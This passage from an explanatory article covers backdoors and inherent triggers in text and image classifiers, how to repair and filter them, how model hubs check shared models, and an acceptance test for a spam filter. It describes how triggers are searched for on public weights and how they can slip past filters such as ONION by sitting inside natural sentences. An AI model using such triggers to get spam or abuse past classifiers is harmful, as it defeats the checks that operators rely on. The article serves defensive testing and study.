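The average success rate fell from 97.8% to 5.8%. (The paper's introduction gives 98.7% as the starting rate, which doesn't match its own results by task.)

All these triggers were planted, and an inherent one may be harder to unlearn without losing accuracy. A classifier can safely ignore "cf", but "refreshing" is useful evidence in a genuine review. The damage would barely change overall accuracy. If 1% of reviews contain the word, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. The user should therefore measure accuracy separately on genuine reviews that contain the trigger words.

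In one encouraging finding for accidental triggers, retraining the code-search models of Chen and colleagues returned the promoted snippets to about the middle of the search results.

### Training against new triggers in every round

Unlearning deals with the triggers that the user has already found. Model hardening repeats the search during training, so that the classifier keeps meeting new ones. For text, the loop would go like this:

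1. Take a batch of correctly labelled texts.
2. Choose a target label and search for a short trigger that works on the classifier as it is now.
3. Insert the trigger into a copy of the batch and keep the correct labels.
4. Train for a few steps on both versions.
5. Go back to the first step with another batch and another target label.

In symbols, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y) + L(f_\theta(x\oplus\delta_\theta),\,y)\big],$$

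where $\delta_\theta$ is the trigger that the search finds for the current weights. Because $\delta_\theta$ changes whenever the weights do, the classifier can't succeed by memorising one word.

Tao and colleagues applied a loop of this kind, based on a method called MOTH, to an image classifier for CIFAR-10. They hardened one copy against fixed patches of changed pixels and another against changes in overall appearance. The table gives the success rate of each kind of trigger:

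| Trigger | Original model | Hardened against patches | Hardened against appearance changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Patch that moves and varies | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Pattern computed for each image | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Half of another image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Photo filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
| Generated change of style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |
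| *Clean accuracy* | *93.07%* | *91.04%* | *92.02%* |

Hardening helped most against triggers similar to those used in training. By analogy, a text classifier hardened against single words at the start of a review might still be vulnerable to six words at the end.

Neither copy resisted the fourth kind, composite triggers, which replace half the picture with part of an image from another class. Tao and colleagues suggest that these triggers don't rely on the small, meaningless details that hardening removes. It also isn't obvious that a classifier should resist them, since half the picture does show something else. The text equivalent would be adding several sentences of praise to a complaint.

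Accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%, which means 29% more mistakes on ordinary images. Running 100 rounds of searching would also take about 13 hours if each round took the eight minutes that DBS needed in Li and colleagues' timing test, though shorter, rougher searches might be good enough during training.

The clearest sign that a repair has failed is that the search keeps finding equally strong triggers of the same size in each round. If the search suddenly stops finding triggers, the result is harder to interpret, because the classifier may have become robust or the triggers may only have become harder for that particular search to find.

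### Pruning and adversarial training

Fine-pruning is based on the assumption that a planted backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs barely activate. The defender runs clean inputs through the model to find these neurons, removes them and fine-tunes the rest on a small clean dataset. Tao and colleagues tried it on their CIFAR-10 models, limiting the loss of accuracy to two percentage points, and then searched the pruned models for triggers. Patch triggers worked as well as before. Appearance triggers became slightly less effective, with a larger drop on one model that had been less vulnerable to begin with. Two other repair methods for planted backdoors, ANP and NAD, did no better.

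Tao and colleagues explain that inherent triggers exploit features the model learned from normal data. Neurons that respond to these features are active on clean inputs, so pruning does not remove them. The same should hold for text, since any neurons that respond to "refreshing" in a trigger also respond to it in ordinary reviews.

Adversarial training teaches a model to label images correctly even after an attacker has changed them slightly, up to a limit called epsilon. Tao and colleagues downloaded five ImageNet models trained this way, with different values of epsilon, and searched them for triggers. At the smaller values, patch triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The search needed a patch larger than the study's limit only at an epsilon of 5, and that model's clean accuracy was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for an ordinarily trained one.

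Adversarial training with an epsilon of 1 cut the success rate of appearance triggers to 20% and lowered accuracy by about five points. With an epsilon of 3, the success rate was 60%, so stronger adversarial training doesn't reliably give more protection against inherent triggers. The nearest equivalent for text would be a classifier trained to withstand synonym swaps, but it may not withstand inserted words.

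### Filtering the input

A filter leaves the classifier unchanged and is meant to catch triggered inputs before they do harm. It suits users who can't retrain the model, but it has to run on every input.

STRIP blends each incoming image with many clean ones and checks whether the predicted label changes. A strong planted patch tends to force the same label whatever lies behind it, so STRIP rejects inputs whose predictions vary too little. It measures the variation by the entropy,

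$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of label $j$. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability.

Tao and colleagues set STRIP's threshold to reject 1% of clean images, then tested it with 1,000 triggered images on each of 20 ImageNet models. STRIP let through fewer than 20% of the triggered images on only four models when the triggers were universal patches, and on only one model when they were label-specific patches. It protected none of the models against appearance triggers. An inherent trigger consists of features like those in ordinary images, so STRIP's blending dilutes it as much as the rest of the image. Activation Clustering, which looks for a separate group of triggered inputs in the model's last hidden layer, failed for a similar reason.

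A stricter method, PatchCleanser, covers different parts of an image in turn to try to guarantee the correct label. In tests by Tao and colleagues, it succeeded for 0.20% of images with inherent patch triggers and for none with the other trigger types. To hide a trigger that is spread across an image, it would have to cover most of the image.

For text, the usual filter looks for words that don't fit. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

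$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. The filter deletes one word at a time and recalculates the perplexity. Suppose a review has a perplexity of 80, which drops to 45 without "cf" and rises to 84 without "film". The filter removes "cf" and keeps "film". ONION, the best-known method of this kind, uses held-out texts to set the threshold for a suspicious drop.

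*BadLLM-TG* includes a test of ONION on planted triggers in BERT classifiers, which gives these success rates:

| Dataset | Rare word, no filter | Rare word, ONION | Sentence, no filter | Sentence, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 95.9% | 19.4% | 99.2% | 86.8% |
| Hate speech | 99.0% | 8.6% | 100% | 94.2% |
| AG News | 83.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 81.6% |

ONION caught most of the rare-word triggers but few of the sentence triggers. Deleting one word from a fluent sentence usually makes it less fluent, so the filter leaves the sentence unchanged. An attacker with an inherent trigger can exploit the same weakness by putting the trigger in a natural sentence. "Tomatoes" stands out after "mood piece", but not in "we were growing tomatoes the summer this came out". Whether the word still changes the label there depends on the classifier, so a user who tests a filter should try the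 trigger in natural sentences as well as in places where it stands out.

Xu and colleagues also ran the most relevant test for inherent triggers, using a simplified version of ONION that removes any word whose deletion lowers the perplexity. On hate speech and film reviews, it cut the success rates of their accidental triggers to between 8% and 20%. But those triggers were strings such as "Code Videos Replay", which are easy to recognise as out of place.

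Planted rare tokens still succeeded 80% to 88% of the time against the same filter, which seems to contradict the results for ONION. Scoring may explain much of the gap, because Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any one of six tokens worked. If each token independently got past the filter 30% of the time, at least one of the six would get past it 88% of the time. An attacker who can resubmit the same spam with different triggers has this advantage in practice.

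Filtering also damages ordinary texts, which makes the classifier less accurate on them. ONION lowered average accuracy from 91.9% to 89.7% in the *BadLLM-TG* test, and the simplified filter lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on film reviews and 5 on hate speech. Filtering is slow too, because a 200-word review needs about 200 extra runs of the language model.

### Defences that need the training data

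Two recent text defences report much better results than ONION, but both start from a training set that contains an attacker's altered texts.

*BadLLM-TG*, from 2026, first estimates the target label from the texts on which the classifier's confidence changes most during early training. A language model then searches for a trigger that makes the classifier predict that label, and the defender adds the trigger to correctly labelled training texts and retrains the classifier. Over three datasets and four kinds of attack, this reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%, while average accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. Accuracy fell much further, from 90.6% to 70.3%, when the trigger was a sentence structure in film reviews.

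In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) repair the classifier by editing its embedding table. They train only the embeddings and flag the tokens whose embeddings change most, because a planted trigger makes the label easy to predict and the model learns it quickly. They do this three times, with different parts of the model and data removed, to catch more complicated triggers. For each flagged token, they take the parts of the embedding that changed most and replace them with values from the padding token, which carries no meaning. A little fine-tuning on clean data then repairs the side effects.

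On film reviews, this cut the success rate of both rare-word and sentence triggers from 100% to about 6% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It was less effective against a trigger based on sentence structure, which still worked 24% of the time. When the attacker altered only 0.7% of the training texts, it reduced the success rate to 7%, while ONION and STRIP both left it above 95%. Jiang and colleagues used versions of ONION and STRIP that clean the training data.

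Neither method has an obvious way to deal with inherent triggers. If the training data contain no altered texts, the first step of *BadLLM-TG* will still select a label, and the language model may then suggest ordinary praise as the trigger. Jiang and colleagues' method might flag "tomatoes" if the word is strongly associated with one label in the data, but it would probably flag "excellent" too, and overwriting that embedding would hurt accuracy. Someone with the full training data could test both methods on a clean copy of IMDB, where only the repair could change an inherent trigger's success rate.

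### Searching again after the repair

The old trigger's success rate is a poor measure of any of these repairs. A classifier can have many triggers of similar strength, as Chen and colleagues found when they barred the tokens of earlier triggers from later searches. The user has to search the repaired classifier from the beginning, with new starting words and for every target label. These invented figures for two repairs show why:

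| Classifier | Old trigger | Best trigger from a new search | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 85% | 85% | 89% |
| Repair A | 12% | 82% | 89% |
| Repair B | 14% | 35% | 88% |

Judged by the old trigger, repair A looks slightly better. In fact, it has only changed which word works.

Removing one trigger sometimes weakens others, but it is hard to predict which. Bouger and colleagues planted eight triggers in language models and then trained copies to ignore one trigger at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed the one for French. Removing the trigger for upper-case text or the one for lower-case text had the same effect. Removing the trigger for the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact. The fixed-sentence triggers survived the removal of any other kind of trigger.

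Researchers found that removing one trigger can help remove another when the two removals would change the model's internal activity in similar ways. They suggest that defenders could plant and remove their own triggers in the hope of also removing an attacker's unknown trigger. Someone with a downloaded classifier could try this, but would still need to search for triggers again to learn whether it had worked.

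The new search should cover the same trigger sizes and positions as the first, with at least as many restarts, and the user should measure the result on texts not used in the repair. Otherwise a lower success rate may only reflect a weaker search. The result also depends on the search tool. When Tao and colleagues searched image models for inherent backdoors, three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65, all of them patches, while the study's own methods found 315 of several kinds.

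Hardening needs care because it trains the classifier against one search method. That method may no longer get a useful gradient from the classifier even though the triggers still work, much as aggressively planted backdoors escaped detection in the experiments of Yan and colleagues. The user can check for this with a second method that doesn't use gradients, such as trying every token when looking for one-word triggers. The user can also search an unrepaired classifier for the same task and try its triggers on the repaired one, since triggers often transfer.

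If the new search finds a strong trigger, the user can add it to the training data and repeat the repair. The success rate of the best new trigger should fall with each round. If the rate stays about the same while the trigger words keep changing, more rounds of the same repair are unlikely to help.

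## Deciding whether to use a model from a hub

Many people who use a shared classifier will neither retrain it nor filter its input, so their main decision is whether to use it at all. The usual checks can show who published a model and whether its files contain harmful code, but a genuine file from an honest publisher can still contain a backdoor that lets a single word control the classifier's output.

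### What the usual checks establish

A file hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a downloader can compare hashes to detect a damaged or altered copy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, points out that this comparison only verifies that a file matches its source. It can't reveal anything that happened before publication.

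A digital signature also identifies the publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list came from that publisher and that no file has changed since. The list can include the tokenizer as well as the weights, which matters for text because a different tokenizer would turn the same text into different numbers for the model to process.

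A signature can't reveal changes made to a model before it was signed. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model hub Kaggle signs each model during upload with the uploader's account identity. This would expose an impostor posing as Meta, but not a change to the weights between training and upload. Google (2025) recommends signing during training and verifying the signature at every later step. Google argues that every user can then trust the model, provided nobody has compromised the training systems. But verifying the signature only confirms that the weights have not changed since training, and an inherent backdoor is already in the weights by then.

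Malware scans look for harmful code in file formats that can run it, such as pickle, the default format for PyTorch models. Newer formats that can't run code store the same weights, so a backdoored model saved in one of them still responds to its trigger.

A model card is the publisher's description of a model. According to *Learning From the Best* (2026), the format covers intended use, performance and limitations, and earlier research found better cards among the 1,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face than among the 1,000 least-downloaded. A good card helps a user judge whether a model suits the task, but the accuracy it reports is normally measured on ordinary texts, few of which contain a trigger. TextAttack's ALBERT classifier for IMDB, for example, does well on ordinary reviews despite its one-word trigger, which would still work if the model carried a valid signature from TextAttack.

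### What hubs, publishers and governments do now

Hugging Face runs every file through a malware scanner each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. A file without a badge may still be in the queue, or its scan may have failed, so a file without a warning hasn't necessarily passed. The company's chief technology officer, quoted by Cisco, says it has used the open-source scanner ClamAV for several years. The hub also lists the outside code that each pickle file imports, according to its *Pickle Scanning* page.

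Other companies supply further scans. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds because code inside a model file isn't always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October that its results would also appear on Hugging Face's file pages. The announcement mentions hidden backdoors as a threat, but the specialised tools it names are for finding unsafe code in model files.

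The word "backdoor" can also mislead people who read scan results. Hugging Face uses reports from the security company Protect AI, whose database has a category called "backdoor". *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) explains that this category covers hidden changes to a model's architecture. An ordinary BERT classifier with an inherent trigger has no such change.

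Model signing is newer, and version 1.0 of the signing software came out in April 2025. At the time, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that hubs gave no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its makers had meant to train. Some large publishers have since adopted signing. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its own catalogue, and Cohere reports in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it has signed all its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM describes its model signing as experimental. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that users still have to enforce signature checks manually at download.

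Many developers don't seem to check models at all. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had publicly flagged and searched for their names in code on GitHub. They found 3,757 (22.1%) in at least one project. Starting from 1,156 Python files, they then looked for common patterns in the code that used these models and found none that verified where a model came from. Their method finds frequent patterns, so it could have missed a few careful developers.

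The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) recommends testing a model before use and periodically afterwards, and keeping a registry of approved versions. The advice to test whether models behave as expected was one of the main additions in March 2026, according to the document's list of changes.

The part of the guidance most relevant to inherent triggers is its discussion of "evasion attacks", which covers inputs written to get past a spam filter. Readers can easily overlook it because the guidance treats backdoors as malicious changes to a model, whereas nobody planted an inherent trigger. The recommended performance tests look for departures from expected results, and a classifier with an inherent trigger may show none unless the tester also searches for triggers.

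### Why sharing raises the stakes

To attack a private spam filter, a spammer usually has to send messages and see which ones arrive, and the operator may notice the attempts. With a public model, the spammer can download the weights and try millions of word sequences in private, so the first message the operator sees may already contain a working trigger. The same trigger works on every copy with the same weights and text processing.

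Nguyen and colleagues describe how widely one DistilBERT-based sentiment classifier has spread. It has more than 655,000 downloads, though this overstates the number of users because automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. Its name appears in 449 GitHub repositories, five of which ship it in software packaged for production use, and 82 applications hosted on Hugging Face use it. Developers have also fine-tuned 24 other models from it, which may have kept any triggers it has. Nguyen and colleagues chose it because scanners had flagged its file for possible code execution. No one appears to have published a search for triggers in it.

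Wide sharing also slows repairs. Even after the publisher uploads a hardened version, copies already in use stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. A company can reduce its exposure by fine-tuning its own classifier and keeping the weights private, although triggers found on one model sometimes work on another, as they did on the commercial tool DeepDi.

### What limits the harm

An attacker needs some control over the input text to exploit a backdoor. Outsiders therefore pose little risk to a company that sorts its own archived reports, and nobody has a reason to interfere with a historian who measures the tone of old newspapers. Accidental triggers can still cause errors in both cases, but an ordinary accuracy test should reveal these errors if they are common.

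The attacker also needs a reason to make the classifier label a text differently than a reader would. Someone who wants a review to count as positive can write a positive review. A trigger is more useful for getting spam or abuse past a filter, because the sender wants people to receive the original message. Spam and moderation filters therefore need stricter testing than a tool that tracks the average opinion of a film.

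Readers may notice odd words, but this only prevents harm if someone reads the text before the label takes effect. For example, the recipient of a spam email sees the trigger only after the filter has let the email through. The sender can also put the words in a footer or hide them with formatting.

There appears to be no public report of a real attack on a text classifier that used a trigger found by searching its public weights. The Australian guidance has case studies on data leaks, poisoned data, malicious model files and flawed software libraries, but none on evasion. *Position*, a 2025 paper on the supply chain of open models, notes that attackers have already exploited some of that supply chain's risks, such as malicious replacement models and poisoned training data.

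The lack of reports is only weak evidence that attacks don't happen. A spam message with a trigger looks much like any other spam that a filter missed, and few operators would search for the words responsible. But attackers have easier methods, such as rewording a message until it gets through, so they may not need to search for triggers.

### An acceptance test for a spam filter

Suppose a company wants to use a BERT classifier from a hub on messages from its website's contact form. The classifier labels each message "spam" or "legitimate", and staff see only those labeled "legitimate". The test results below are invented.

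The company first considers the possible harm. Anyone can send a message through the form, and the worst likely outcome is that a phishing message reaches an employee. Losing a customer's message, on the other hand, costs sales. The company decides in advance that no trigger may get more than 20% of otherwise blocked spam through. This limit is lenient, since a spammer who sends 1,000 such messages could still get 200 through. As Reese and colleagues note, even a backdoor with a low success rate can be enough if an attacker is able to use it many times. If a single message could authorise a payment, a limit of 1% would make more sense.

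Next, the company chooses the longest trigger it will test. A spammer can add as much text as the form allows, so there is no natural maximum. The company settles on ten tokens. It will test triggers of one, three and ten tokens at the start and the end of each message.

The company then collects real messages from its own form. It removes near-duplicates, because 200 copies of one advert would tell it little more than one copy. For each label, it sets aside 40 messages for the search, 200 for choosing the best trigger and 200 for the final test. The final spam set contains only messages that the classifier blocks when nothing is added, so any change of label is caused by the added words. The company has to run 212 spam messages through the classifier to get these 200, so the classifier normally misses about 6% of spam.

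For single-token triggers, the company can try BERT's whole vocabulary. With two target labels, two positions and 40 messages, this takes about 4.9 million classifications. For triggers of three and ten tokens, it runs DBS from five starting points for each label and position. These 40 searches take a little over five hours at eight minutes each. The company also runs DBS on a copy of the model with a planted trigger, to check that the search can find one.

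These are the results for the 200 blocked spam messages, with control words for comparison. The margins are for 95% confidence.

| Words added | Labelled "legitimate" | Share | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random words | 6 | 3% | 2 |
| Ten common words from customers' messages | 52 | 26% | 6 |
| Best single token | 30 | 15% | 5 |
| Best three tokens | 98 | 49% | 7 |
| Best ten tokens | 170 | 85% | 5 |

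If a share $p$ of $n$ messages flip, the margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For 170 flips in 200 messages, $p$ is 0.85 and the margin is 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. The trigger's true success rate on messages like these is therefore probably between 80% and 90%. Halving the margin would take four times as many messages. The margin accounts only for chance in which messages ended up in the test, not for a stronger trigger that the search missed or for changes in next year's spam.

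More messages are worth collecting when the estimated range reaches the company's limit. The single-token result has a range of 10% to 20%, so the true rate could be at the limit. With 800 messages and the same share of flips, the range would narrow to about 12.5% to 17.5%, which is entirely below the limit. Zero flips in 200 messages would mean a rate below about 1.5%, but only for the trigger tested.

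The ten-token trigger far exceeds the limit. It would let about 860 of 1,000 spam messages through, compared with about 57 normally. Two employees read a sample of the altered messages and agree that they are still spam, so the classifier is wrong to let them through. The common words also exceed the limit, so a spammer could get more messages through by copying phrases from polite customers.

In the other direction, the best ten-token trigger makes the classifier label 150 of 200 genuine messages as spam. It consists of strings that no customer would write, and an outsider can't add them to a customer's message. The company therefore checks tokens that appear in its customers' messages. The worst of these flips 9 of 200 messages, or 4.5%. The company decides it can tolerate this if someone looks through the spam folder once a week.

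The company now has four options:

- **Accept** the classifier as it is, which its own limit rules out.
- **Repair** it, then search again from the beginning.
- **Add human review** for the messages that could do the most damage.
- **Reject** it and look for another.

The company first tries to repair the classifier. After hardening, the best trigger from a new search flips 44 of 200 blocked messages, or 22%, give or take 6 points. That is much better but not clearly within the limit, so the company has a trained employee check every message from a new sender that contains a link or an attachment, about 30 a day. If there were 5,000 such messages a day, this would be impractical, and rejecting the classifier would be better. A replacement from the same hub would need the same test, since it might have different trigger words.

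Finally, the company records the hash of the approved files, along with the tokenizer and the length at which the software cuts off messages. The hash can confirm that the classifier in use is the one the company tested, though it can't reveal a trigger. The company has to repeat the test for every new version, as the Australian guidance recommends for model registries, and whenever the messages change substantially.

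### TrojAI's recommendations

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations rigorously test AI models before using them in critical systems, through either a certification body or a dedicated "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. They also recommend several layers of defence: careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filtering while the model is in use, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. They advise organisations that use AI in critical roles to invest in security research as well.

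These recommendations are mainly meant for planted backdoors. Provenance checks do little against inherent triggers, and someone who downloads a finished classifier has no control over its training data. Testing and monitoring are more useful. Monitoring works best against an attacker who reuses the same words rather than switching between many triggers. The company in the example could collect spam that employees report and look for short phrases that are common there but rare in genuine messages. If the same strange footer turns up in spam from 15 different senders, it is probably worth testing as a trigger.

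Reese and colleagues also warn that no current repair is guaranteed to remove a trojan completely. They list how to tell planted trojans from natural ones as a subject for further research, but a buyer can reject a filter that fails the test without knowing which kind it has.

A small company is unlikely to have a red team, and there is no established certificate of trigger resistance that it could ask a publisher for. Reese and colleagues call for standardised testing methods for AI security. A standard for text classifiers would at least have to specify the trigger sizes, target labels, control words and how to count successes, since published studies differ on all of these.

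### Should publishers release trigger tests?

Publishers could run the test once and put the results on the model card, which already has a place for limitations. If the maintainers of each of the 449 repositories that mention the DistilBERT sentiment classifier ran the 40 searches in the example, they would use about 2,400 hours of computing repeating the same work. Published results would also let users compare classifiers on more than accuracy and give publishers a reason to harden their classifiers.

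The report could give attackers a working trigger. Many users would not react in time, judging by how many flagged models still appear in public code, though some of those projects may be abandoned or may have added the model before anyone flagged it. Software publishers face a similar problem when they announce a security flaw, but they can often send users an automatic update. A downloaded classifier usually stays unchanged until someone replaces it.

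Keeping the triggers secret offers limited protection, though, because anyone with the weights can run the same search. Tao and colleagues printed two of their text triggers and released material from the study on GitHub, arguing that people should be aware of the threat. Secrecy is least useful when the words are obvious, as with a trigger made of praise, and more useful when the search took a lot of time and computation, because an attacker would have to repeat it.

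A reasonable compromise is to publish the success rates, trigger sizes and search method immediately, and give the exact trigger words only to the publisher until a repaired version is available. The delay should have a time limit, since some publishers will never respond. Releasing the words after that lets users check their own copies, including fine-tuned ones.

The report should also include the results for control words and for a planted trigger that the search was supposed to find. Otherwise, a publisher could get an excellent score by running a weak search, and users might trust the classifier more than if it had not been tested.
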